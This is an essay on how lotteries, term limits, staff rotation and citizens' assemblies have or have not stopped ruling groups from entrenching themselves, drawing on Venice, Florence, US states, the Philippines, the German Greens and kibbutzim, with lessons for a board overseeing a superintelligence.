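No dynasty emerged after Venice adopted its ten-round procedure for electing doges in 1268. Seven of the 43 doges before then came from the previous doge's family, and six of those were sons following their fathers. After 1268, only two doges came from their predecessor's family. Both were brothers of the previous doge, and Mowbray and Gollmann show that chance could easily explain both cases. But Venice had already ended father-to-son succession in the mid-eleventh century by abolishing doges' power to appoint a co-regent, who was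 in effect a chosen successor. No one from the incumbent's family was elected doge between then and 1268. The ten rounds may have helped keep family succession from returning.

Long tenure was another danger, since doges had no fixed term. Yet they served 6.85 years on average after 1268, down from 11.35 before. The median also fell, from 11 years to 6, so a few very long reigns do not explain the difference. The usual explanation is that electors preferred older candidates because they did not want to be stuck with a bad doge for decades. Late medieval doges were about 65 on average when they took office. Smith, Crowley and Leguizamon (2020), in *Long live the doge?*, describe this as an informal term limit. Electors could adjust it by choosing an older or a younger man, and no doge could evade it indefinitely, because his term ended when he died.

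This is plausible, but the ten rounds may not have caused the fall in tenure. Venice changed in many other ways, and electors under the old rules could have chosen old men too. An informal limit of this kind is also unreliable. Foscari, who won in 1423, was doge for 34 years, longer than anyone before or after him. Relying on old age to limit tenure would be an especially poor safeguard for AI overseers, since a superintelligence might well help them live longer.

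Scholars often connect Venice's stability with its voting rules. Genoa is a useful check because it also used a complicated mixture of lots and votes, yet its factions kept fighting. After a revolt in 1528, the city tried to abolish the distinction between its old and new nobility. It grouped all noble families into 28 clans and filled a council of 400 by lot every year, giving each clan a roughly equal share of the seats. The council elected the doge and other leaders by simple majority. Molinari (2023), in *Much ado about nothing*, calculated that the new nobles had a more than 90% chance of controlling the council, although the old nobles were close to half of the nobility.

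The size of the draw explains much of this. If a faction has 45% of a large pool, it has about a 38% chance of a majority among nine people drawn at random, but only about a 2% chance among 400. A large random sample closely matches the pool, so a faction with a narrow majority wins almost every time. A lottery does not share out power by itself. In Genoa, the two sides did that through an informal agreement, reached within a few years, to take turns with the office of doge, and the city later reduced its use of lotteries.

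### The Florentine bags

Florence used the lot more directly. Its three highest bodies were the Signoria, which had eight priors and a chairman called the Standard-bearer of Justice, and two advisory colleges, one with twelve members and one with sixteen. Members of the Signoria served for two months, the college of twelve for three, and the college of sixteen for four, so the city had to fill (9 × 6) + (12 × 4) + (16 × 3) = 150 of these places every year.

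Belloc, Drago and colleagues (2022), in *Wealth Accumulation and Institutional Capture*, describe three steps.

1. Neighbourhoods and guilds put forward names, and a commission voted on them. This was the scrutiny, which the city held roughly every five years.
2. Officials put slips with the approved names into separate bags for the different offices, districts and groups of guilds, so that each would have its share of the places.
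3. When an office fell vacant, a notary drew names until he found someone who could serve. He passed over men who had died, left the city, fallen behind with their taxes or not reached the minimum age, which was forty for the Standard-bearer and thirty for everyone else.

Florence also limited repeat service. A man who had just left office could not return to the same post for a year, or hold another of the highest offices for four months, and his relatives had to wait eight months. The Florentines called a man "seen" if his name was drawn from the bag and "seated" if he took office. Between 1393 and 1479 it took 34,546 draws to fill 10,375 places.

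*Online Tratte of Office Holders 1282-1532* (Herlihy, Litchfield and colleagues, 2000) shows some of the leather bags from a drawing of names in 1431, along with a slip bearing the name of Zanobi Strozzi, who was nineteen and too young for any of the offices. His name was drawn only once, in March 1472, and he was not seated.

According to Brown University's *Brief Historical Overview*, Florence kept the bags in a locked chest in the sacristy of Santa Croce and opened them in front of the Signoria and other officials. These precautions protected the slips once they were in the bags, but not the earlier selection of names. The commission that approved the names consisted of the men then in the three highest bodies and eighty other prominent citizens chosen by members of the government. The people in office therefore strongly influenced who could succeed them, even though they could not know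 whose name would be drawn or when.

Ruling groups also found ways to improve their odds. From about 1387, officials drew three of the eight priors, half of those allotted to the major guilds, from a special small bag called the *borsellino*, which held the names of men the government considered loyal. According to the records, officials rejected fewer of these names before finding a man who could serve, which suggests that someone had checked the names in advance.

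Still, the main draw seems to have been honest for a long time. Belloc and colleagues cite several historians who held that it remained random until at least the late 1420s, among them John Najemy, who wrote the standard study of Florence's early electoral politics. But the winners did not necessarily govern. *Florentine politics and the ruling class, 1382-1407* (Witt, 1976) quotes friends of the chronicler Giovanni Cavalcanti, who told him in the 1420s that "many were elected to office but few to the government" and that the real decisions were made at dinners and in studies.

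### How the Medici took control of the names

A fiscal crisis gave the Medici their opportunity. Florence fought expensive wars in the 1420s and had to borrow from its richest citizens. Cosimo de' Medici, a banker, became the largest lender, and he and a close relative supplied 28% of the voluntary loans the city received between 1427 and 1434. He also built a network of families tied to him by marriage, credit and favours.

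In 1433 the lottery produced a Signoria, Florence's governing council, that included allies of the Albizzi family. The council banished their rival, Cosimo de' Medici. A year later another draw brought in some of his supporters. They summoned an assembly of citizens, which approved a *balìa*, a commission with special emergency powers. The commission recalled Cosimo and exiled the leader of the Albizzi. The city then reviewed again who was eligible for office and filled new bags with their names for future draws.

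This last step mattered because, under the old practice, a new scrutiny did not cancel earlier approvals, and officials drew from the oldest bags first. Names approved under one ruling group therefore kept coming up under the next, which must have slowed attempts to pack the pool. Belloc and colleagues find traces of the change in the records. After the Medici ordered entirely new bags, far fewer of the names drawn belonged to dead men. More belonged to boys and young men, because families liked to have their sons' names in the bags as a sign that the sons would one day belong to the elite.

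The Medici also relied on officials called *accoppiatori*, who could preselect the candidates for a drawing. Florence had used them occasionally since the 1340s, but they became important under the Medici. Nicolai Rubinstein's *The Government of Florence under the Medici* gives the fullest account, and Belloc and colleagues draw heavily on it. Cosimo rarely held office and left the constitution formally unchanged. *Crise, pouvoirs d'exception et assise d'une domination* (2023) attributes the family's decades of domination to the emergency commissions and its control of the electoral lists.

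Counting the families in office would not have revealed any of this. Between 1393 and 1426, 387 families held the highest offices. Over the next thirty years, 145 new families joined them and took about a fifth of the places. Office-holding was, if anything, slightly less concentrated than before. Belloc and colleagues explain that the Medici let in newly taxed families that had been demanding a share of power, and gained their support in return.

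The bias appears when the families are sorted by allegiance. For each surname, Belloc and colleagues tested whether its members' names came up unusually often. Before 1427, only three families with a known allegiance came up significantly more often than the rest, one close to the Medici and two opposed to them. Between 1427 and 1456, all the families with a known allegiance that came up significantly more often belonged to the Medici network. After that, all the families with a known allegiance that came up significantly less often were opponents of the Medici. The test is limited because it uses allegiances from 1426 alone and many families have none on record. But the timing and direction of the bias are hard to explain by chance.

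Holding office also became more profitable. Before 1427, each extra term was associated with a rise of about one percentile in the city's wealth ranking, but this link disappeared when Belloc and colleagues looked only at differences in service that came from luck in the draw. For terms held between 1457 and 1479, the rise was about 4.5 percentiles. This doesn't prove by itself that office made men rich, because the draw was no longer random and the Medici may have favoured men who were already getting richer. Loan records strengthen the suspicion that it did. The city paid both factions about the same rate of interest before the takeover, but paid the Medici's supporters significantly more afterwards.

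### A fair draw from a closed list

Venice and Florence differed more in who controlled the pool of candidates than in how their lotteries worked. Membership of Venice's Great Council was largely hereditary after 1297, so a doge's faction could not easily add its friends or remove its enemies. This made the pool stable, but also unjust. Belloc and colleagues cite research by Puga and Trefler on how a group of merchant families had used the profits of long-distance trade to turn Venice into an oligarchy. The lottery then helped prevent any one of those families from dominating the others, but it did nothing for the great majority of Venetians, who were excluded from it.

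In Florence the pool was wider, and the city renewed it regularly, which let new families in. But each renewal also gave whoever controlled the scrutiny a chance to shape the pool. Even after Florence expelled the Medici in 1494, sixty years of drawings under their influence helped determine who could sit in the new republic's Great Council. The council had more than 3,000 members and admitted men who had been drawn for the highest offices, or whose close relatives had been.

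A fair lottery reproduces, on average, the balance of factions in the eligible pool. If a board of nine overseers is drawn from a large pool and one faction makes up a quarter of that pool, the faction has about a 5% chance of a majority. If its allies compile the next list and raise its share to 60%, the chance rises to 73%, though the draw is still random. An auditor who watched only the drawing would find nothing wrong. To discover the fraud, she would have to compare the new list with the old one and find out why each name was added or removed.

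## Do term limits and compulsory rotation break up ruling groups?

The Medici dominated Florence even though its highest officials changed every few months, so short terms alone do not break up a ruling group. But this was an extreme case, because one family controlled the list of candidates. Modern term limits mostly apply to offices filled by open elections, and enough places have adopted them that researchers can compare places with and without them.

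### Turnover in the American states

Between 1990 and 1994, 21 American states limited the terms of state legislators, mostly through voter-proposed ballot measures. Niemi and Rulison (2011), in *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures*, count 15 states where the limits survived. Courts or legislators removed them in the other six. North Dakota's voters adopted limits in 2022. The most common limit is eight years in a chamber, though some states allow six and others twelve. Supporters hoped that ordinary citizens would replace career politicians, serve for a while and return to their jobs.

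A term limit guarantees some turnover. If nobody may serve more than *k* terms, at least 1/*k* of the seats must go to new members at each election, on average. With two-year terms, that is 33% for a six-year limit, 25% for an eight-year limit and 17% for a twelve-year limit. Average turnover in state legislatures fell from more than 50% in the 1930s to less than 25% in the 1980s, so a twelve-year limit might require less turnover than a legislature already had. Such a limit would affect only the members who stayed longest, though they may well be the most powerful.

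*Time, Term Limits, and Turnover* (Moncrief, Niemi and Powell, 2004) found that term limits halted the long decline in turnover in US state legislatures during the 1990s, and that shorter limits had a larger effect. In Michigan, where members of the lower house could serve for only six years, 60% of the house was new after the 1998 election. The share of new members in the upper house later reached 84%.

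But most of the newcomers were politicians too. Niemi and Rulison report that they had at least as much experience of elected office as newcomers in states without limits, and that women and ethnic minorities did no better under limits than elsewhere. Members who reached their limit often ran for another office. In states with limits of six to eight years, moves from the lower to the upper house rose by 150% between 1994 and 2002, and more than twenty former senators went back to the lower house. The same kind of people held the seats even as individuals changed places, as with the German socialists in Michels's account who took turns as congress delegates.

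Term limits did more to unsettle ruling parties. *Out with the Old, In with the Republicans* uses more than twenty years of turnover data and finds that limits reversed party majorities in state legislatures, mainly benefiting Republicans. A party that has held a chamber for decades depends on well-known incumbents, and a limit removes many of them at once. This is the best American evidence that term limits can break up an established group, but it should be read with some caution because Republicans gained ground across the country in the 1990s, including in states without limits.

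A term limit can also make an incumbent safer until the limit takes effect. A strong challenger has good reason to wait for the seat to fall vacant, especially if that is only two years away. Niemi and Rulison cite studies of Michigan and California that found no significant increase in competition after the limits began, and the number of landslide victories in California rose.

### Where the influence went

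Members who can serve for only six or eight years have less time to learn the work. Niemi and Rulison cite research in which term-limited legislators knew less about policy and procedure. They also report that these legislators supervised government agencies less, largely because they lacked experience.

Much of the evidence about influence comes from surveys. In 2002, Carey, Niemi and colleagues surveyed legislators in all fifty states in *The effects of term limits on state legislatures*. They found that limits had virtually no effect on the types of people who served, but that the executive branch gained influence while party leaders and committee chairs lost it. An earlier book by Carey, Niemi and Powell, *Term Limits in State Legislatures*, also found that power moved to governors, and possibly to legislative staff.

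Budget records are more reliable than legislators' opinions in surveys, since a legislator who misses the old leaders may exaggerate what has changed. Thad Kousser and John Straayer, whose work Niemi and Rulison summarise, examined budgets in several states and found "a significant erosion of legislative independence". Legislators under term limits had less incentive to challenge the governor's figures and fewer resources to do so.

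The effects of term limits can be hard to isolate. In California, the 1990 ballot measure that introduced them also capped the legislature's spending on itself, so members lost experienced staff at about the same time as they lost experienced colleagues. Cain and Kousser report mixed results, and some things, including political careerism, hardly changed. Bills became broader and more complex after the limits took effect, perhaps because members relied more on staff to write them.

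Shay (2021), in *Do Term Limits "Limit" the Speaker?*, compared states between 1981 and 2015 and found that Speakers, who preside over the lower houses, had stronger institutional powers in states with term limits. The two studies measure different things, so this need not contradict the survey. A Speaker may have more authority under the rules but less personal influence than a predecessor who had known everyone for twenty years. Inexperienced members may also give the Speaker more authority because they need someone to organise the work.

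The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Limits* describes how newly elected members of the Florida House began choosing, almost immediately, the Speaker who would lead them five years later. Term limits prevented any Speaker from staying for decades, but they encouraged members to choose a future Speaker before most of them could have learned who was good at the job.

Findings on whether term limits strengthen lobbyists are mixed. Term-limited legislators rely more on lobbyists for information, and a lobbyist with thirty years' experience has an advantage over a member with two. But limits also break up friendships between lobbyists and powerful veteran legislators. The Cato Institute, which supports limits, cites evidence from Maine, Michigan and Ohio that lobbyists disliked having to build new relationships. Niemi and Rulison add that new members tend to be more suspicious of lobbyists even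 though they need them more. Limits therefore probably shift influence from lobbyists with a few powerful friends to those with good information.

Niemi and Rulison find no clear evidence that term limits made legislation better or worse, which is reassuring for supporters of limits. But legislative staff can do much of the technical work, and a later legislature can usually repair a bad law. Overseers of a superintelligence might not get a chance to correct a bad decision, so the finding is weak evidence about whether they could safely lose experienced members.

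Voters loosened the term limits for state legislators in California in 2012 and in Michigan in 2022. Both states now allow members to serve twelve years in total, and they can spend all twelve in one chamber. Members can therefore stay in one job long enough to learn it, but they can serve fewer years overall than under the old rules.

### The last term

A legislator who cannot run again has less reason to please voters. This effect is hard to measure because legislators who win several elections may be more capable or hard-working than those who lose early. Comparing members in their last terms with everyone else would mix up the effect of the limit with any such differences.

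Fouirnaies and Hall (2018) compared each legislator with the same legislator in earlier terms, and checked how colleagues in the same chamber changed over the same period. Their data covered about 6,000 legislators, 780,000 bills and 16 million votes. In the published version of the study, members in their last term missed about 12.7% of votes instead of 10%. They sponsored roughly 1.6 fewer bills than they otherwise would have, against an average of 27, and their committee work fell by about 8%. The fall in committee work may partly reflect party leaders giving assignments to members who could serve again.

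These losses are modest for the chamber as a whole. In a house with a three-term limit where nobody leaves early, a third of the members are in their last term at any time, so a 6% fall in their bills reduces the total by about 2%.

Fouirnaies and Hall found no evidence that state legislators became more extreme or more moderate in their last term. This matters for a board of overseers because a member who waited until the last term to pursue a private agenda would do more damage than one who worked a little less. But an overseer might have far more opportunity to do harm than a state legislator, who has few secrets and many colleagues.

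The fall in effort was largest among members who never sought office again. The Society Pages summarizes research with a similar result, in which members without further ambitions abstained more often on substantive votes, while those seeking another office did not. Ambition kept members working, but it also gave them a reason to please whoever could help them get their next job, such as a party leader or an industry. An overseer who hoped to join the company that built the system would probably work hard too, but to impress that company.

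Very short terms have their own drawbacks. After some redistricting, state senators in Arkansas, Illinois and Texas drew lots to decide who would serve for two years and who for four. Titiunik (2016), in *Drawing Your Senator from a Jar*, used these lotteries as an experiment. Across the three states, senators with two-year terms abstained more and introduced fewer bills, and they did not seem more responsive to their constituents. These senators could run again, so the result is about term length, not term limits. Because chance decided who got which term, hidden differences between the groups are less likely to have skewed the result than in most of this research.

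### Families that keep the seat

The Philippines adopted term limits in its 1987 constitution, after the fall of Ferdinand Marcos. Members of the lower house, governors and mayors may serve at most three consecutive three-year terms. Powerful families controlled many of these offices, so the reform tested whether limiting how long one person can serve also limits the power of a ruling group.

Querubin (2013) studied term limits in the Philippines in *Political Reform and Elite Persistence* and, in a passage quoted in *Report on Term-Limits Part II*, says he found no statistically significant effect on political families' persistence in power. An incumbent who reached the limit could move to a different office and put a relative in the old one. Querubin also found that good challengers waited for incumbents to reach their limit, which made incumbents safer until then. Researchers in the United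 States had noticed the same pattern, but in the Philippines a challenger who waited might then have to run against the incumbent's son.

A mayor who reaches a term limit may also be succeeded by his wife. Labonne, Parsa and Querubin (2020), in *Political Dynasties, Term Limits and Female Political Representation*, found that the limits led to a large increase in the number of women who ran for mayor and won, but that female relatives of the departing mayors accounted for the entire increase. The increase is therefore not evidence that the limits opened politics to outsiders. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, they suggest that mayors who leave because of a limit may be younger than those who retire by choice, and may not yet have a son old enough to run.

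Elections did not prevent this. Voters could reject the relative, but a family with money, a famous name and control of local jobs has a large advantage. Members of powerful clans made up an average of 81% of governors, 78% of members of the lower house and 69% of mayors between 2007 and 2016, according to the Inquirer's *Lifting term limits won't end political dynasties*.

Some Filipino politicians argue for abolishing term limits because the limits have failed to remove dynasties. They reason that a mayor who could stay in office might not bring his wife and children into politics. Rappler's *Abolishing term limits will entrench dynasties* points out that families passed offices to relatives before the limits existed, and argues that the lack of other reforms, such as support for alternative leaders, is more to blame. *Term Limits and Political Dynasties in the Philippines* adds that giving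 entrenched clans more time has not reliably produced better development. Both arguments seem stronger than the case for abolition, since the limits' failure to remove dynasties is not evidence that dynasties would shrink without them.

The constitution also requires the state to prohibit political dynasties, but it leaves Congress to define what a dynasty is. Most members of Congress came from political families, so the ban depended on them writing a law that would restrict their own families.

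### Presidents who stay

A president has more ways to evade a term limit than a mayor does, including changing the limit. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) surveys every attempt at evasion since 2000. It covers 234 presidents in 106 countries, according to the University of Virginia School of Law. About a third of those who reached the end of their term made a serious attempt to stay, and two-thirds of these attempts succeeded, according to the researchers' summary in Democracy Chronicles, *How Authoritarians Subvert Constitutional Constraints*. This means that roughly two in nine presidents who reached the limit got past it.

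They seldom did so by openly ignoring the constitution. The main methods were legal, at least on the surface.

1. Amending the constitution. Paul Kagame did this in Rwanda, as did Abdelaziz Bouteflika in Algeria and Xi Jinping in China.
2. Installing a successor who will take instructions. Russia's constitution barred Vladimir Putin from a third consecutive term in 2008, so he became prime minister under his ally Dmitry Medvedev and returned to the presidency in 2012.
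3. Persuading judges to reinterpret the limit. In Bolivia, Evo Morales got permission to run again from a court full of sympathetic judges.
4. Adopting a new constitution and claiming that earlier terms no longer count. Alberto Fujimori used this argument in Peru.
5. Delaying the election. Joseph Kabila stayed in office in the Democratic Republic of the Congo for two years after his last term should have ended.

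El Salvador has since combined the first and third methods. In 2021 the party of President Nayib Bukele replaced the judges of the constitutional court, and the new judges let him run for a second consecutive term. In July 2025 the legislature, which his party controlled, abolished the term limit. *The Twice and Future President* (Mulholland, 2025) examines possible loopholes in the US two-term limit, after the Trump Organization began selling "Trump 2028" merchandise and Donald Trump suggested he was open to a third term.

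Versteeg and colleagues found that courts mostly validated presidents' attempts to stay in office past their limits, although legal scholars had often expected courts to enforce those limits. In a notable exception, Colombia's constitutional court stopped Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term in 2010. Presidents often choose the judges, so a court is an outside enforcer only if someone else appoints its members and the president cannot easily replace them.

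Versteeg and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants to enforce a term limit may do better to build a broad resistance movement. In Burkina Faso, Blaise Compaoré tried to amend the constitution in 2014 after 27 years in power, and mass protests drove him out of the country. A clear limit probably helps such movements because everybody can see when a president has exceeded it, whereas people may disagree for years about whether a leader has abused an emergency power.

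The same finding is discouraging when applied to the overseers of a superintelligence, because they might need little cooperation from anyone else. Enforcement would have to begin before they could use the system to do without that cooperation.

Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, propose making term limits easier to obey by requiring presidents to leave for only one term. A president who can hope to come back has less reason to destroy the constitution, and rivals get a chance to build up their strength in the meantime. Research on American legislatures offers some indirect support. The Journalist's Resource reports that the fall in bill sponsorship among members in their last term was concentrated in states that ban them permanently, rather than in those where they only have to sit out a term.

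Term limits do not always break up a ruling group. Putin left the presidency for a term but kept much of his power throughout. A temporary exit helps only if the successor is independent of the person who left.

### The Greens rotate their deputies

The German Greens grew out of environmental and peace groups that distrusted professional politicians, and they wanted their deputies to stay close to the party's ordinary members. To prevent oligarchy, a party congress in Sindelfingen adopted rules for future deputies on rotation, pay and ties to the grassroots (Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, 2008). This was in January 1983, two months before the Greens first won seats in the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament.

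Green deputies were to give up their seats after two years, halfway through the parliamentary term. Each had a successor, the *Nachrücker*, who worked with the group in Bonn during the first two years and then took the seat. The deputies also agreed to live on roughly a skilled worker's wage and donate the rest of their pay. In March the Greens won 5.6% of the vote and 28 seats, so the plan needed 56 people.

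German election law helped rotation, because a seat won from a party list goes to the next available candidate on that list when a deputy resigns. There is no by-election, and the departing deputy cannot choose an heir. The successors had also spent two years watching the work before they took over, which should have preserved some of what the deputies had learned.

The party could not enforce rotation because Germany's constitution leaves deputies free to follow their consciences and not bound by instructions. It could ask them to resign but could not remove them. Most left in 1985. Petra Kelly, a founder of the party and its best-known member abroad, refused and stayed in the Bundestag until 1990. Otto Schily, another prominent deputy, left a year late. The people with the most public support could therefore ignore the rule most easily, although a safeguard against dominant leaders should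 make it hardest for them.

Rotation also wasted experience and made the Greens' work harder. Their deputies left just as they had learned how the Bundestag worked, while the larger parties still had members who had sat on the same committees for decades. Deputies and their successors had to share offices and influence, and some of them did not get on.

In 1986 the Greens replaced the two-year rule with rotation after a full four-year term. They gave up rotation in 1991 as part of a wider effort to become more professional, after the West German Greens had lost all their seats in the December 1990 election. Rotation was probably not the main cause of that defeat, since the campaign had focused on climate change when most voters were thinking about reunification. But the defeat strengthened the members who wanted a more conventional party.

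Deputies who rotated out did not necessarily lose influence. Christa Nickels, who discussed the experiment in an interview (Vechtel 2009, *Christa Nickels zu den grünen Anfängen im Kreis Heinsberg*), left the Bundestag in 1985 and returned in 1987. Joschka Fischer also left in 1985, and by the end of the year he was environment minister in the state of Hesse. He later became foreign minister and dominated the party for years without ever being its chairman. He kept his influence after rotating out because it came from his reputation and political skill.

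### Managers and patrons in the kibbutz

Kibbutzim, the Israeli communities whose members traditionally owned almost everything in common, kept rotation going for much longer. Members took turns managing the farm branches, the factory and the community's finances, and usually changed jobs every two or three years. This practice, called *rotatzia*, was meant to stop managers from becoming a separate class. Managers received no extra pay, so they had less to lose by stepping down.

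The kibbutzim seem to have had enough capable people to rotate managers. Researchers surveyed all the workers in 33 farm branches and 27 industrial plants, examined documents, and found that more people had the potential to manage than the organisations needed at any one time. Former managers also stayed in the community, so a new factory head could ask the previous one for help at dinner.

Reuven Shapira, an anthropologist and kibbutz member, thinks this picture leaves out the people at the top. Kibbutzim belonged to national federations and jointly owned large purchasing and industrial organisations. Managers inside each kibbutz normally rotated, as did many in the joint organisations, but the leading figures in the federations stayed. Yitzhak Tabenkin and Meir Ya'ari, who led the two largest federations, remained dominant for about four decades. Shapira argues that leaders who kept their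 positions for life became oligarchs.

On his account, rotation below them made this worse. A manager whose job would end in three years needed another one, and the permanent leaders and their allies could help find it, so managers had a reason to be loyal and keep their criticisms to themselves. Critics tended to leave, and when a leader finally went, his successor was often a loyalist who continued the old policies without the ability to question them.

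Much of Shapira's case rests on histories of particular organisations, which cannot show how the federations would have developed without rotation. Tabenkin and Ya'ari were founders with devoted followers, and they might have stayed in charge under almost any rules. But the mechanism Shapira describes is plausible. Rotation makes people think about their next job, so it can increase the power of a stable group that controls those jobs. This fits the American finding that legislators who want another office behave differently from those who don't.

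Shapira thinks successful leaders may serve well for a long time before they begin to decline, and that organisations need a way to replace them at that point. A fixed limit applies regardless of when the decline begins, so it will remove some good leaders too early and some bad ones too late. Its advantage is that nobody has to persuade the leader, or the leader's friends, that the decline has begun.

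### Strangers are harder to bribe

Rotation could also help against capture by outsiders, a problem that is easier to study in a laboratory than in a government. Officials hide corruption, so researchers cannot measure it well before and after a reform. Governments also tend to introduce rotation after a scandal, when everybody is already more careful.

Abbink (2004), in *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, ran an experiment prompted by the German federal government's regular rotation of staff as a precaution against corruption. He paired people who could offer bribes with people who played public officials. An official could accept a bribe and then decide whether to return the favour by making an inefficient decision. In one version the pairs stayed together, and in the other Abbink randomly formed new pairs in every round. When the pairs changed, bribes were significantly lower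 and led to fewer inefficient decisions.

Rotation can reduce bribery without making officials more honest, because it makes corrupt officials less reliable to the companies that bribe them. No court will enforce a bribe, so a company that pays an official has to trust him to deliver. An official who expects to deal with the company again has a reason to keep his word. If they will never meet again, he can keep the money and do nothing.

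Later experiments mostly agree. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* found that officials in both countries were less likely to return favours for bribes when they dealt with strangers. German participants who played companies anticipated this and offered bribes less often. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, where officials had committed themselves to returning favours, rotation did not reduce the share of companies that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes.

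These results support rotation for auditors and inspectors, who deal with outside parties one at a time. They apply less well to a small board of overseers. The participants were strangers playing for modest sums, and the company in the experiment could not pass on what it had learned or promise the official a job in five years. A real company can approach each new overseer and build a reputation for rewarding those who help it. Rotation would do little against such a company unless rules also limited what overseers may do after they leave.

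### Enforcement, heirs and memory

New York City shows why the people bound by a limit should not control it. In 1993 voters limited the mayor, the City Council and other officials to two terms, and in 1996 they rejected a proposal to allow three. In 2008, as Mayor Michael Bloomberg approached the end of his second term, the Council voted 29 to 22 to allow a third. The change also let many of the councillors seek another term. Voters restored the two-term limit in 2010 by about three to one, but Niemi and Rulison note that the proposal applied only to officials elected from 2013 onwards. Those already in office could still serve three terms. The new rule also restricted incumbents' ability to change their own limits, as the Council had done in 2008.

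Voters in New York had an independent way to overrule the Council, though it took them two years. American states that have term limits generally have them because voters could impose them without the legislature's consent, and Niemi and Rulison doubt that legislators would limit themselves in states where voters lack this power. In 1995, the House voted on four versions of a constitutional amendment to limit congressional terms, and none got the necessary two-thirds. Most of the Greens' deputies followed the party's voluntary rule, but the most famous one did not. A limit on overseers would therefore need an enforcer whose members the overseers do not appoint and whose power does not depend on the system.

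How successors are chosen matters as much as when members must leave. When a Green deputy resigned, the seat passed to someone on a list the party had fixed before the election. Philippine mayors had no such constraint, and many of their seats passed to their wives. Restrictions on relatives, such as Venice's rule that a nominee's family couldn't vote for him, would help against dynasties of that kind, but they wouldn't have stopped Putin from handing over to Medvedev, an ally who wasn't related to him. A small board would be safer if departing members had no say in choosing their replacements.

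Limits also work better when an office can keep its knowledge when experienced people leave. Almost all legislatures with term limits have introduced training programmes for new members, and members tend to hire more experienced staff. Niemi and Rulison think these measures soften the loss of experience but may not make up for it. The Greens' two years of shared work was a more thorough solution, but it required two people for every seat. Staggered terms need fewer people, since experienced members remain to teach the new ones. Written records also help if the next office-holder can understand them without asking their author.

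Overseers who rely on experienced staff face the same problem as a rotating board run by its permanent secretary, and their staff might include the AI system itself.

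## Can randomly chosen citizens judge technical questions without being steered?

A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected group of residents who hear evidence, deliberate and report on a public question. According to *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021), more than 40 organisations in over 25 countries were running such assemblies by 2021. Members may have only a few weekends to learn the subject, while officials with term limits have a few years to learn their jobs. A company or party can't easily get its own people onto an assembly, but whoever briefs the members may be able to lead them to a conclusion. The more technical the subject, the more members depend on the briefing.

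### From ten thousand letters to one panel

Organisers usually draw lots twice, first to choose thousands of residents to invite and then to choose the panel from those who volunteer. Brett Hennig co-founded the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for assemblies. In the panel discussion *Debating Sortition* (Hennig, Lafont and colleagues, 2023), he gave 10,000 as a typical number of invitations. Flanigan and colleagues put the usual response rate at 2% to 5%, so 10,000 invitations would produce 200 to 500 volunteers.

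These volunteers tend to be older and better educated than the general population, as *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) notes, so organisers set quotas for features such as age, gender and education. Quotas make the panel look more like the public, but they also give volunteers unequal chances of being selected. Suppose 200 people volunteer for a panel of 40, and 150 of them have degrees, although only half the population does. A simple lottery would give each volunteer a 20% chance and produce a panel with about 30 graduates. To get 20 graduates and 20 non-graduates, the organisers have to give each graduate a 13% chance (20/150) and each non-graduate a 40% chance (20/50).

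If quotas covered only one feature with two groups, a separate lottery for each group would be enough. The ten real assemblies that Flanigan and colleagues studied had between four and eight categories of quotas, and finding any panel that satisfies them all can be computationally hard. Older programs added one person at a time, choosing at random among those who seemed unlikely to break a quota later. This usually produced a valid panel but did not control each person's chance of selection. In the largest dataset, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 seats, an average chance of 6.4%, but one older program, LEGACY, gave at least one of them a chance of no more than 0.03%. It tended to give low chances to people who had several features that were common among the volunteers.

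Flanigan and colleagues' program, LEXIMIN, starts with a small collection of valid panels and gives each panel a probability. It sets these probabilities to make the lowest chance any volunteer has of being selected as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. It adds panels until no other panel would improve the result, then draws one from the collection. In the largest dataset, this raised the lowest chance to 2.6%. Across all ten datasets, the volunteer least likely to be selected had between 26% and 65% of the chance that an equal lottery would have given.

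The method also allows a public draw. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers converted LEXIMIN's result into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999, and drew three digits with lottery machines. Each volunteer could see how many of the panels included them. People could therefore check the odds as well as watch the draw, which is a considerable improvement on Venice's practice of having a boy found outside St Mark's draw the lots.

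Some problems remain even when the draw is fair. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that quotas for women and for young people don't guarantee enough young women. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) tries to choose panels that would stay representative if some members dropped out. No program can select people who never enter the pool. In the panel discussion with Hennig and colleagues, the political scientist Sonia Bussu said that homeless people, immigrants and many young people are often missing from organisers' lists, and that people who distrust institutions may throw the invitation away.

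### Lying to get a seat

Someone who badly wants a seat can exploit LEXIMIN, because volunteers report their own features and the program favours those whose features are scarce in the pool. If the panel must include a young rural resident without qualifications and only one volunteer claims to be one, that person is certain to get a seat. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, describe how volunteers can guarantee their own selection by guessing which features are scarce and claiming to have them.

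The obvious remedy is to keep the highest chance as low as possible, which the Minimax method does. Unfortunately, it often leaves many volunteers with no chance at all. Baharav and Flanigan propose a compromise called Goldilocks, which minimises

(highest chance ÷ average chance) + γ × (average chance ÷ lowest chance).

The number γ sets how much weight the method gives to low chances compared with high ones, and the researchers mostly use γ = 1. In the example with 200 volunteers, the score is 40/20 + 20/13.3 = 3.5, compared with 2 for perfect equality.

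On seven of nine real datasets, Goldilocks came within 10% of both the best possible minimum and the best possible maximum. The table shows the dataset where the two aims conflicted most.

| Method | Lowest chance, as a share of the best achievable | Highest chance, as a multiple of the best achievable |
|---|---|---|
| LEGACY | 0% | 2.18 |
| Minimax | 0% | 1.00 |
| LEXIMIN | 100% | 3.50 |
| Goldilocks | 70% | 1.38 |

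A larger pool also helps more under Goldilocks than under LEXIMIN. Suppose a tenth of the volunteers lie about themselves, and every combination of features is common in the pool. Under Goldilocks, the most that one liar can gain is roughly proportional to √*c*/*n*, where *c* is the number of liars and *n* is the number of volunteers. This ratio falls from 1.6% to 0.5% when the pool grows from 400 to 4,000. Under LEXIMIN the corresponding ratio is *c*/*n*, which stays at 10% whatever the size of the pool.

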